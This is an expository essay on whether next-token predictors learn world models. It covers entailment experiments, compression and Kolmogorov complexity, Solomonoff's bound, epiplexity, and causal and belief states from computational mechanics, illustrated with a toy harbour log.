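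A more general theorem in the paper's appendix makes no assumption about cooperation. Text probabilities determine a semantic relation, such as entailment, if and only if any two assignments of meaning that disagree about the relation give different probabilities to at least one text. This is close to an exact version of premise 1. In the harbour, "The lamp is blick" rules out "The lamp is dorn" under either set of meanings, but the log is the same whichever colour each word means. The theorem doesn't provide a method for extracting the relation, and there may be no computable one.

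### The test on real text

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, ran the entailment test on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using sentence pairs already labelled for entailment. On the broad datasets, the scores separated entailed pairs from other pairs more accurately than chance, and the separation tended to improve with better language models. But entailed pairs scored higher than the others, although the theory predicted they would score lower. The direction also varied with the kind of sentence, and pairs whose entailment depended on "and" or "or" matched the theory's prediction.

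The likely reason is that people repeat themselves more than the theory allows. Merrill and colleagues looked for sentences that followed from the five before them. The rate ranged from 0.24 per cent of sentences in Wikipedia to 1.88 per cent in a collection of news articles. If speakers always avoided redundancy, it should be at most about one in 22,000. About 44 per cent of the examples were repetitions and 36 per cent were summaries or conclusions. One restaurant reviewer, for example, complained at length about watery oysters and then said the oysters were disappointing.

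Repetition for readers who missed something the first time doesn't seem to account for the reversal, because a version of the test designed to cancel out this effect was still reversed. A more promising suggestion is that explaining a conclusion makes it easier to take in, which reduces the effort of stating it. That could reverse the test, but it doesn't yet explain why "and" and "or" behave differently. Merrill and colleagues also say the models' errors in estimating probabilities might be responsible.

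The results support the idea that text probabilities carry information about entailment, but not the 2022 formula for extracting it, which oversimplified how people write. The results also concern only the models' outputs, so they don't show that a network represents entailment internally.

### What the words leave out

Even someone who knows a language perfectly can't always tell what a sentence means without knowing the situation. Cheng and Cotterell measure how much is missing. For an intended meaning $M$, an utterance $U$ and a context $C$,

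$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

The uncertainty about a sentence's meaning that remains after hearing the words equals the uncertainty that would remain even in context plus the uncertainty that context resolves. If a sentence has two equally likely readings and the situation always settles which one is right, the first term is zero and the second is one bit. No representation of that sentence alone could yield the right reading more than half the time. Cheng and Cotterell derive a general limit of this kind for any network, however it is trained.

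The test used about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which left out a pronoun that viewers could work out. The accuracy ceiling for identifying the intended pronoun was about 93 per cent. A simple rule, which uses the pronoun if it is there and otherwise guesses "I", was right 85 per cent of the time, and language models did little better. Models also trained on images had the same difficulty.

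Cheng and Cotterell conclude that systems trained only on text learn "provably impoverished" representations of intended meaning. But this limit comes from the input, and a native speaker who read a single line on its own would face it too. Their definition of context includes the earlier conversation, which a language model often has. A model that reads the whole conversation may therefore recover much of what a single line leaves out.

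### What a perfect text predictor could know

A perfect predictor of the harbour log could have most of what the strongest claim about world models requires. It could have states for the lamp and the boats, and a rule for how tonight's state affects tomorrow's. It would still lack labels linking those states to the things they represent. Here the missing information is a single bit, which one labelled photograph of the lamp would supply.

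Human text contains far more relations than the log does. A perfect predictor of human text could have a detailed model of how colours, places and people's motives are related, and of how situations usually develop. It would still lack a link from its words to anything it could see or touch, though if the relations are distinctive enough, a little evidence from outside the text might establish most of the links at once. It could not know about a thermometer error that left no trace in any text. You also can't tell from the log alone whether the lamp keeps the boats in or the keeper lights it to match what the boats do, so even a perfect predictor of the log might not know what would happen if someone changed the lamp.

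## Compression as an argument for modelling the source

Sutskever argued in 2023 that a network learns about the process behind a text in order to compress the text's statistics well. A mathematical theory much older than language models connects compression to finding the source of the data. In its simplest form, the argument is that text has a compact source and the shortest description of the text contains that source, so the best compressor must contain it too. Since a good predictor is also a good compressor, a good language model should also contain the source. The link between prediction and compression is a theorem, but the rest of the argument is weaker than it looks.

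### Turning predictions into a file

Arithmetic coding uses a model's predictions to compress text. A token that the model gave probability $p$ takes about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, which is the model's loss on that token.

In the earlier example, a model given "The capital of France" assigns "is" a probability of 0.8, then "Paris" 0.9, then a full stop 0.5. The encoder starts by dividing the range from 0 to 1 among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities, in a fixed order that the decoder also uses.

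- Suppose "is" comes first in the order. It gets the range from 0 to 0.8.
- The encoder divides this range again. If other tokens come before "Paris" and take the first tenth, "Paris" gets 0.08 to 0.8.
- The full stop comes first in the next division and gets half of that, 0.08 to 0.44.

Any number in the last range identifies the whole continuation, so the encoder picks a short binary one. The digits 010 stand for the numbers from 0.25 to 0.375, all inside that range. Two digits aren't enough, because 00 covers 0 to 0.25 and 01 covers 0.25 to 0.5, and both extend beyond the range. The decoder runs the same model, finds that 0.25 falls in the range for "is", divides that range as the encoder did, and repeats this until it has recovered the text.

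The three losses are 0.32, 0.15 and 1 bit. They total 1.47 bits, which rounding brings to 3. The same ten characters take 80 bits in an ordinary text file. Rounding happens only once per text and adds at most two bits, so for a long document the compressed size is practically equal to the total loss. Training a model to reduce its loss is therefore the same as training it to make smaller files, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) emphasises.

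### Language models as compressors

Researchers were already using neural networks to compress text in the 1990s. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces the idea that compression measures intelligence through a 1999 proposal to use text compression as an intelligence test and the Hutter Prize of 2006, which rewards compressing Wikipedia. Delétang and colleagues tested large language models, including DeepMind's Chinchilla, as compressors on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale image patches and recorded speech. The results below give the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

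| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general purpose) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2 (general purpose) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG (for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small transformer trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
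| The same Chinchilla, counting its parameters | 14,008.3 | 14,048.0 | 14,021.0 |

(The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla lower figures, 43.4 per cent for images and 16.4 per cent for speech.)

Chinchilla compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC, even though it was trained mainly on text. A small transformer trained only on Wikipedia more than doubled the size of both kinds of data. Chinchilla seems to pick up the patterns in each 2,048-byte chunk while processing it, which needn't require any information about what the photographs show. Its text result may also slightly overstate its performance, because its training data included Wikipedia and it may have memorised some of the passages.

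The last row adds the size of the model to the size of the file. Seventy billion parameters at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes, which makes the model impractical for compressing a single gigabyte. For ten terabytes of similar text, the parameters would add only 1.4 percentage points. Delétang and colleagues found the same trade-off with small transformers: each amount of text had a best model size, beyond which extra parameters took up more space than they saved.

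Later work has been mostly practical. *Information Capacity* (2025) rates models by how well they compress text relative to the computation they use. *LUMI* (2026) points out that a text model can't compress images on its own, because something has to translate pixels into tokens and the model's predictions back into probabilities for pixels. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) conveys the content of a model's answer without preserving the exact words, in some cases using under ten bits. A message can be that short only if the receiver already has nearly everything needed to reconstruct the answer.

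### Counting the model

If the model's size doesn't count, compression is too easy, because a model that stores a whole text can give it a probability of one. Kolmogorov complexity avoids this problem by counting everything needed to reproduce the text. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and stops. The first million digits of π look random, but their complexity is low because a short program prints them. A million rolls of a fair ten-sided die almost certainly have no program much shorter than the digits themselves. Switching to another programming language changes $K$ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the text.

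A two-part code divides the description into a model $H$ and the data given the model:

$$L(x) = \min_H \left[ L(H) + \log_2 \frac{1}{P(x \mid H)} \right]$$

A more complicated model is worth using only if it saves more bits in encoding the data than its extra rules take to write down. In the harbour log, three nights in ten are blick, and blick nights come in runs. Suppose the chance of a blick night is 0.65 after another blick night and 0.15 after a dorn one. A model with only the overall rate uses an average of 0.88 bits per night, and one that also includes the runs uses 0.71. If the extra rule takes 100 bits to write down, including it shortens the total description only after about 575 nights, so the shortest description of a month's log would leave the rule out even though it's true.

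Prequential coding avoids sending the model at all. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes each token using the network's current predictions, and then both train on that token before the next. The length of the compressed file is the sum of the losses at each step plus the length of a short training program. Early tokens take more bits because the network has not yet learned to predict them, and the receiver has to repeat the entire training run to read the file.

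### Solomonoff's bound

Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, worked out how to predict a sequence while assuming little more than that a program could compute its source's probabilities. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) explain the method in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. Every program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions, and programs that predict the data badly lose weight.

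Let $\mu$ be the true source of a sequence of bits and $M$ Solomonoff's predictor. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{a} \big(M(a \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(a \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] < K(\mu)\ln 2 + O(1)$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the sequence so far, $a$ is a possible next bit, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for the source. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the expected squared errors add up to less than 693 plus a constant, even over a sequence of a trillion bits.

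This works because the true source is one of the programs in the average, with a weight of about $2^{-K(\mu)}$. So $M$ gives every text at least that fraction of the probability that $\mu$ gives it. Taking logarithms shows that $M$'s total loss is at most about $K(\mu)$ bits higher than the true source's, no matter how long the text is. The squared errors add up to at most this extra loss, measured in nats.

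Solomonoff's predictor eventually predicts as well as the source, but it doesn't necessarily identify the source. Two programs that always make the same predictions keep the same relative weights, because new data changes both weights by the same factor.

Another approach is to predict with the single program that gives the shortest two-part description. Hutter (2009) proved in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* that its predictions also converge to the truth, but the choice of program might never settle. In one of his examples, the true source is a coin with a fixed bias, and the other candidate is a coin whose bias fluctuates around the same value by less and less. The shortest description can keep switching between the two forever, although their predictions become indistinguishable.

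Picking one program can also lead to many more mistakes than taking a weighted vote. Suppose there are a million possible deterministic rules, ordered from simplest to most complex, and the last one is true. Someone who always uses the simplest rule that hasn't yet failed could make 999,999 mistakes, while a vote that gives suitably more weight to simpler rules would make only about 40.

### From the shortest description to a network

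The source of human text may not be very compact. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that a very short program simulating the basic laws of physics could model natural data, though no physically possible observer could run it for long enough. But to predict the text of this particular world, the program would also need a lot of information about which world it is, such as who lived where and what they did. Hilberg's law, discussed later, concerns how the number of such facts grows with the amount of text.

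The shortest description of a text might not contain the text's true source. With enough text, a description that uses the true source will be close to the shortest possible, but other descriptions might be too. Suppose a harbour log records a lamp and boats, but doesn't show whether the lamp follows the boats or the boats follow the lamp. A program for either can be equally short, so compressing the log doesn't show which is right.

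There is no general way to find the shortest program that prints a given text. To be sure that a program is the shortest, you'd have to rule out all the shorter ones. Some of those run for a very long time without printing anything, and no general method can tell which of them will eventually stop. Solomonoff's predictor averages over infinitely many programs, so a computer can only approximate it.

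Training doesn't select for the shortest program. The loss covers only the second part of the two-part code, so a network can fill billions of parameters with memorised phrases without increasing the loss. Prequential coding suggests a partial answer to this objection. If a network sees each text only once, memorising one text helps it predict the next only where the two overlap. To keep the sum of its losses low, it has to quickly learn patterns that carry over to new text. That favours general regularities over memorised passages, but only indirectly, and it doesn't single out the shortest program.

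The remaining problem is speed. A transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token, and a short program may need far more.

### A short program that no efficient predictor can use

A pseudorandom generator expands a short random seed into a much longer string that no efficient test can tell from a random one. Cryptographers can build such generators if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Multiplying large primes is probably a one-way function. Most cryptographers believe one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which is an open problem.

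Suppose a cryptographically secure generator turns a 256-bit seed into a billion bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of the output is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator. Solomonoff's predictor would soon give most of its weight to programs that produce the right output, and from then on it would make almost no errors. An efficient predictor can't do noticeably better than guessing, because if it did, it could be used to distinguish the output from random bits. Its total loss therefore stays at about a billion bits.

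No efficient compressor could shorten this string either, but *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) gives a case where compression is easier than next-token prediction. A generator turns a seed of $n$ bits into $2n$ bits, and each text consists of the output followed by the seed. A compressor can store only the seed, because the decoder can run the generator again. That takes $n$ bits, which is the best possible. A next-token predictor has to predict the output before it sees the seed. If one-way functions exist, then for large $n$ every efficient predictor needs nearly $n$ extra bits or more. With a 1,000-bit seed, that would be roughly 2,000 bits instead of 1,000. If the seed came first, the predictor could run the generator too, and the gap would disappear.

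Mazor and colleagues also prove that the gap can't arise with compressors that preserve alphabetical order, meaning that a text earlier in the alphabet gets an earlier code. All texts with the same opening then occupy one unbroken range of codes. A predictor can find the two ends of the range by repeated halving and calculate the opening's probability from the width of the range. Arithmetic coding preserves alphabetical order, and an efficient compressor that does so matches some efficient predictor to within two bits per text.

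This example shows that when a text has a short description, it does not always mean that a good, efficient predictor must have found it. Ordinary text is probably much easier to predict than this example, because learning some of its patterns usually helps even if the predictor can't learn others.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues therefore measure information relative to an observer with limited time. They take the two-part code and allow only programs that run within a time limit $T$. Let $P^*$ be the program that minimises the expected total for data $X$:

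$$P^* = \arg\min_{P} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

The epiplexity of the data, $S_T(X)$, is the length of $P^*$. The time-bounded entropy, $H_T(X)$, is the expected number of bits that $P^*$ needs to encode the data. Epiplexity thus measures the structure worth learning within the time limit, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random afterwards.

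Coin flips have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a tiny program can give every sequence the same probability. A repeating pattern has little of either. Finzi and colleagues prove that pseudorandom output resembles coin flips for any observer limited to polynomial time, with entropy close to its full length and epiplexity close to a constant.

In the most interesting cases, a limited observer has to learn more than the source contains. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells. At each step, a rule sets every cell's new colour based on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. There are eight combinations, so eight bits specify the rule. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. The transformers learned Rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, almost immediately. They made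 no progress on Rule 30, whose output was effectively random to them. On Rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, and the estimated epiplexity was much higher than for the other two, although all three rules are eight bits long.

Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide. A predictor with enough time needs only a short program that applies the rule repeatedly. If it has too little time for that, it does better to learn which patterns exist, how fast they move and what happens when they collide, which takes a longer program.

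To test this, Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that wrote out the rows in between. With more computation, the direct networks improved and their epiplexity at first rose. Beyond a certain point, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and the epiplexity of the best solution dropped sharply. The step-by-step networks had probably learned the rule, though the researchers measured losses and description lengths and didn't examine the networks' internal workings.

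A language model can't simulate physics, so to predict text it may have to learn about chairs, weather and people's motives, none of which a program for the laws of physics would need to list. This almost reverses the compression argument. It partly supports the idea that good prediction takes a lot of structure, but that structure would be a set of useful regularities rather than a copy of the source.

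A predictor may also need more than the source when it lacks some of the source's information. In another experiment, each sequence came from a random table of transition probabilities between eight symbols, and the networks were given only part of the table. They had to use that part and estimate the rest from the sequence so far, whereas the program that generated the data didn't have to estimate anything. The networks reached the loss that requires both methods, and their epiplexity was higher than when they were given the whole table or none of it. Finzi and colleagues compare this to Sutskever's detective novel, whose author can choose the murderer first and doesn't have to work out who did it.

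They prove much less than these experiments suggest. If one-way functions exist, some sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which is very slow. For real data, they rely on estimates. The simplest is the area between a network's loss curve during training and its final loss, which comes from prequential coding but isn't a rigorous measure of program length. A more careful method adds up the KL divergence between a teacher network and a student, and usually gives a figure several times smaller. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither method naturally gives a signal that takes little enough compute to guide training batch by batch.

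Finzi and colleagues used the more careful method to estimate that web text has more epiplexity than chess games, which have more than small images. More than 99 per cent of the information in the images was random, and even in the web text only a tiny fraction was structure.

Epiplexity also measures only the amount of structure a predictor learns, not the kind, so memorised names and spelling conventions count as much as knowledge of how things work. The chess games give a hint about the kind. The networks had a harder task when the records gave the final position before the moves, and both entropy and epiplexity were higher than when the moves came first. After further training, the networks from the harder task were about as good at chess puzzles as the others and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Their performance suggests they may have learned more about the board, but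 nobody checked whether they represented it internally.

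## What an optimal predictor must know: causal states and belief states

According to Premise 2, the best prediction of the next token depends on latent facts. Computational mechanics, a theory that began with a 1989 paper by the physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young, makes this idea precise. It starts from the past text instead of the facts behind it, and defines which differences between pasts an ideal predictor must take into account.

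### Which differences between pasts matter

A statistic of the past is anything one can calculate from it, such as its last three tokens. Shalizi and Shalizi, in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*, call a statistic $\sigma$ sufficient if it carries as much information about the future as the whole past does:

$$I[\sigma(\text{past});\,\text{future}] = I[\text{past};\,\text{future}]$$

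In the harbour log, the chance of a blick night depends only on whether the previous night was blick (0.65) or dorn (0.15), so last night's entry is a sufficient statistic. The last ten entries are also sufficient, but the nine older ones don't improve the prediction. A sufficient statistic is minimal if one can calculate it from every other sufficient statistic, just as one can get last night's entry from the last ten.

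Crutchfield and Young's construction groups together all the pasts that imply the same distribution over futures. Each group is a causal state:

$$\epsilon(\text{past}) = \{\text{past}' : P(\text{future} \mid \text{past}') = P(\text{future} \mid \text{past})\}$$

The harbour log has two causal states, one for pasts that end in "blick" and one for pasts that end in "dorn". A series of coin flips has one, because past flips don't change the odds of future ones. A pattern that repeats every seven tokens has seven.

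Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved in *Computational Mechanics* that the causal states are the unique minimal sufficient statistic. They are sufficient because all the pasts in a causal state give the same distribution over futures, so the state predicts as well as the past itself. A statistic that lumps together pasts from two causal states predicts worse than the full past, because its best prediction is a blend of two different distributions, and a blend has more entropy than its parts have on average. A sufficient statistic therefore never mixes causal states, so its value determines the causal state, which makes the causal states minimal. Any other minimal sufficient statistic can differ from them only in its labels, except on pasts that have zero probability.

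Stated precisely, premise 2 is that an optimal predictor needs to distinguish two pasts if and only if they imply different distributions over future text. Latent facts matter to the predictor only to the extent that they affect these distributions.

Causal states also have transition rules. If two pasts are in the same causal state and the same token follows both, the longer pasts also share a causal state. Otherwise, some later event would be more likely after one of the longer pasts than after the other. The token followed by that event would then be more likely after one of the original pasts, which contradicts their being in the same state. A predictor can therefore discard the text, keep only the causal state and update it with each new token. The states and their transitions together make up the ε-machine of the process. In theory, they are the two things that the strongest claim about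 world models requires.

The theorem doesn't imply that every optimal predictor works like this. The whole past is also a sufficient statistic, and a transformer can attend to any token in its context window. The causal states are the smallest memory that allows optimal prediction, but cross-entropy loss doesn't penalize memory use. The theorem also doesn't account for the computation needed to make a prediction. In Yudkowsky's example, the number 8633 is a sufficient statistic for its own factors, no matter how hard they are to find.

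Shalizi and Crutchfield also assume that the statistics of the process don't change over time, which is doubtful for human text. That assumption isn't essential. Shalizi's *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes* (2016) credits the probabilist Frank Knight with a 1975 version that doesn't need it. It also counts at least six independent inventions of the basic idea, the oldest by the philosopher Wesley Salmon in the 1960s.

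### Tracking a hidden state

Suppose now that a hidden Markov model produces the tokens. A predictor that knows the model but can't see its current state can keep a belief state, which lists the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. Let $\eta$ be this list, written as a row, and let $T^{(x)}$ be a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the model, when in state $i$, emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$. After the token $x$, the new belief state is

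$$\eta' = \frac{\eta T^{(x)}}{\eta T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

This update is Bayes' rule. Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator adds up the entries of $\eta T^{(x)}$. That sum is the probability the predictor gave to $x$, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to one.

Shai and colleagues illustrate it with the zero-one-random process, which emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its three hidden states are the positions in this cycle. In the order zero, one, random, the matrices are

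$$T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A predictor that starts at an unknown point in the cycle has the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first token is 0, then $\eta T^{(0)}$ is (1/6, 1/3, 0). The entries add up to 1/2, so dividing by 1/2 gives the new belief (1/3, 2/3, 0). The token was either the fixed 0, which is followed by a 1, or a random bit, which is followed by the fixed 0. The first possibility is twice as likely. If the next token is 1, the first token must have been the fixed 0, so the predictor can be certain that a random bit comes next. If the first two tokens are instead 1 and then 0, the belief becomes (1/3, 0, 2/3) and then (1/2, 1/2, 0).

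| Text so far | Belief (zero, one, random) | Next token is 0 | Token after next is 0 | Next two tokens are both 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 0 | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 01 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

Three tokens are always enough to determine the position. Once the position is known, the belief state moves around three states, each of which assigns probability 1 to a single position. These three states are also the causal states.

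A belief state is always a sufficient statistic, because it fixes the distribution over futures, but it isn't always minimal. A hidden Markov model of the harbour might include the keeper's mood, even if mood never affects the log, and a belief state for that model would contain probabilities for moods. Belief states depend on the model chosen to describe the source, but causal states depend only on the distribution of the text. Researchers have looked for belief states inside transformers, most recently in *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026), but those experiments concern premise 4.

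### Why the loss rewards distinctions that matter later

The training loss scores one token at a time, and the next token has the same probabilities after an empty text, "01" or "10", so it may seem that a predictor could treat these three texts alike.

A predictor that kept only the number 1/2 could give the right probabilities for the next token, but not for the token after it. Suppose the next token is 0. If the text before it was "01", the token after it must be 0. If the text before it was "10", the token after it must be 1. If the 0 is the first token of the text, the token after it is 0 with probability 1/3. The predictor could not tell which of these cases it was in, because the number it kept is the same in all three.

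Suppose that, after "01", a predictor correctly gives the next token a probability of 1/2, but then continues as if the text had just started. If the next token is 0, it gives the following 0 a probability of 1/3, for a loss of 1.10 nats. If the next token is 1, it gives the following 0 a probability of 2/3, for a loss of 0.41 nats. An ideal predictor would have no loss on that following 0, so the mistake adds an average loss of 0.75 nats, one token after the predictor makes it.

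Shalizi and Shalizi state the general result that a statistic is sufficient for the whole future if it is enough to predict the next token optimally and can be updated using only its old value and the new token. This follows from the chain rule, because updating the statistic after each token gives the correct probabilities for every next token in a long continuation. The sum of single-token losses therefore tests predictions at every distance into the future.

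This argument applies most directly to a predictor that has to carry its memory forward. As Shai and colleagues point out, a recurrent neural network, which passes a fixed-size state from one token to the next, must retain everything that will matter later to predict optimally, but the implication for transformers is much less obvious. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it could leave "01" and "10" undistinguished until the difference affects a prediction. The loss depends only on how good each prediction is, not on how early the transformer computes what it needs.

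What a predictor must know also depends on how far ahead it has to predict. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that causal states are optimal "for the hardest job", which is predicting futures of all lengths. If two pasts differ only in what they imply about the text 10,000 tokens later, a predictor that never has to predict that far ahead can merge them without losing accuracy.

### What a predictor stores and what it gains

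The statistical complexity of a process, $C_\mu$, is the entropy of its causal states:

$$C_\mu = \sum_s P(s)\log_2\frac{1}{P(s)}$$

Statistical complexity is the amount of information about the past, in bits, that an optimal predictor has to keep. The three positions of the zero-one-random process are equally common, so its statistical complexity is $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. In the harbour log, three nights in ten are blick, so its statistical complexity is 0.88 bits.

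The excess entropy, $\mathbf{E}$, is the mutual information between the entire past and the entire future. It is also the total loss that a predictor saves, over the whole of the future, by having the past. Someone who starts reading the zero-one-random process in the middle should expect to lose 1 bit on the first token, 0.92 on the second and 0.67 on the third. From then on the average is 0.33 bits per token, the same as for someone who knew the position all along. The extra losses on those three tokens come to 1.58 bits, which is the excess entropy. (For human text it might not even be finite, a possibility that Hilberg's law raises.)

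The excess entropy can't be larger than the statistical complexity. The causal state $S$ carries all the information that the past has about the future, and no variable can carry more information than its own entropy, so

$$\mathbf{E} = I[S;\,\text{future}] \le H[S] = C_\mu$$

The two are equal if the future always reveals which causal state the process was in, as it does for the zero-one-random process, where a long enough continuation shows which tokens were fixed. The harbour log's future doesn't always reveal the state. An optimal predictor has to store last night's entry, which takes 0.88 bits, but later entries depend on it only weakly, so the excess entropy is just 0.17 bits. *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* (2010) calls the difference crypticity, the part of the stored information that a process doesn't pass on to its future. Here it is 0.71 of the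 0.88 bits.

### Predicting can take more memory than generating

Yudkowsky argued that predicting a text is generally harder than writing one. Hidden Markov models give this an exact form.

Suppose the harbour keeper copies the previous night's entry one night in a hundred, and on other nights records the lamp's state, which is blick three times in ten whatever happened before. The chance of a blick entry is 0.307 after a blick entry and 0.297 after a dorn one. Because these probabilities differ, an optimal predictor still has to keep last night's entry, which has an entropy of 0.88 bits. A program that generates the log can choose one night ahead whether to copy. It then needs to keep an entry only if the next night's entry will be a copy, so its memory has an entropy of 0.09 bits.

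This fits the finding in *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) that the gap between prediction and generation is greatest when the symbols are almost independent. If they were completely independent, the predictor would need no memory. The paper works out the smallest generator for every two-symbol process of this kind.

The example also shows that optimal prediction can require information that barely affects the loss. A predictor that ignored last night's entry would lose only an extra 0.00007 bits per night. The theorem about causal states applies equally whether the difference is that small or a full bit, so it doesn't support premise 3, which is about whether training removes such losses.

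Some sources with very few hidden states have optimal predictors with infinitely many states. Marzen and Crutchfield (2014) analyse a two-state example, the Simple Nonunifilar Source, in *Informational and Causal Architecture of Discrete-Time Renewal Processes*. In a version where each choice has probability 1/2, state A always emits a 1, then either stays in A or moves to state B. State B either emits a 1 and stays in B, or emits a 0 and returns to A. A 0 therefore shows the source is now in A, but a 1 emitted from A can leave it in either state.

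After $n$ 1s since the last 0, the probability that the source is in B is $n/(n+1)$, which is 1/2 after one 1, 2/3 after two and 3/4 after three. The chance that the next token is 0 is half of this, so it goes 1/4, 1/3, 3/8, 2/5 and so on without ever repeating. Each count of 1s is therefore a separate causal state, and the optimal predictor needs a counter with no upper limit even though the generator needs only one bit of memory.

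In practice the counter needs little memory. Long runs of 1s are rare, so the statistical complexity is only 2.71 bits. A predictor that treated all counts of twenty or more alike would be slightly wrong at about one token in 95,000.

According to *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space $\epsilon$-Machines* (2020), finite hidden Markov models normally have infinitely many causal states when a token can lead from one state to two others. A three-state example called mess3 has uncountably many. Still, a belief about three hidden states consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so two numbers are enough to specify it. An optimal predictor of mess3 needs unlimited precision in those two numbers, but an approximate predictor can round them.

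### States made of predictions

The discussion so far has described the predictor's task using hidden states. In 2001, *Predictive Representations of State*, by Littman, Sutton and Singh, showed that a system's state can be described without them, using the probabilities of what might happen next. A test is a possible sequence of future actions and the observations that follow them or, for text, a possible continuation. A predictive state representation is a set of tests whose probabilities are enough to calculate the probability of every other test.

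For the zero-one-random process, two tests are enough: that the next token is 0, and that the next two tokens are both 0. Their probabilities are 1/2 and 1/6 at the start, 1/2 and 1/2 after "01", and 1/2 and 0 after "10". These pairs of probabilities distinguish the three cases without referring to positions in the cycle. One can recover the beliefs about positions from them (the probability that a random bit is due is twice the probability of two 0s), but prediction doesn't require it.

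Littman and colleagues describe a system with five positions in a row. One action, "float", moves it a step left or right at random. The other, "reset", sends it to the right-hand end and returns a 1 only if it was already there. Just after a reset, another reset is certain to return a 1. The chance is 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four, and it keeps falling towards 0.2. Two successive numbers from this sequence are enough to identify how many floats there have been since the last reset. Two predictions can therefore replace a belief about five positions, although the rule for updating them isn't linear. Littman and colleagues also proved that, with linear update rules, a system never needs more tests than its smallest hidden-state model has states.

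It may need far fewer. Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, imagine an infinite table with a row for every past, a column for every future, and the probability of that future given that past in each cell. The rank of the table is the largest number of rows of which none is a linear combination of the others, and it equals the number of predictions that a linear representation needs. A hidden Markov model with $k$ states always produces a table of rank $k$ or less. But Singh and colleagues cite a source, constructed by Herbert Jaeger, whose table has rank 3 and which no finite hidden Markov model can reproduce. Three predictions describe its state completely, because the rules for updating predictions may contain negative numbers, while the probabilities of moving between hidden states can't be negative.

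### Do predictors recover causes?

Sutskever claimed that a network learns some representation of the process that produced the text. The theory instead identifies causal states, which are classes of pasts that needn't correspond to the parts of any real mechanism. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same distribution of text. The causal states are the same for all of them.

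The original harbour log, with its chances of 0.65 and 0.15, could come from storms that tend to last, or from a lamp whose colour is independent each night and a lazy keeper who copies the previous entry half the time. In both cases the causal states are "last night was blick" and "last night was dorn". If the keeper is lazy, whether he will copy tonight is a latent fact that influences the text, as in premise 1. But earlier entries give no evidence about it, and once tonight's entry is written, it makes no difference to later ones, so an optimal predictor doesn't need to track it.

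As with the lamp and the boats, perfect prediction of the log doesn't reveal which mechanism produces it, or therefore whether tearing out last night's page would affect tonight's entry. In *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017), Crutchfield calls the ε-machine a process's "effective theory" and its equations of motion. It is fair to call the log's ε-machine a theory of the log, but not of the harbour.

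The name "causal state" therefore suggests more than the theory claims. Shalizi and Crutchfield say that causality enters their theory only "in an extremely weak sense", in that one kind of event regularly follows another. Shalizi later wrote that physicists use the word "causal" more casually than statisticians do, and that the construction selects among naturally occurring sequences rather than describing what would happen if someone made a sequence occur. For example, a text that reports a falling barometer will usually be in a different causal state from one that reports a steady barometer, but forcing the barometer's needle down doesn't cause a storm.

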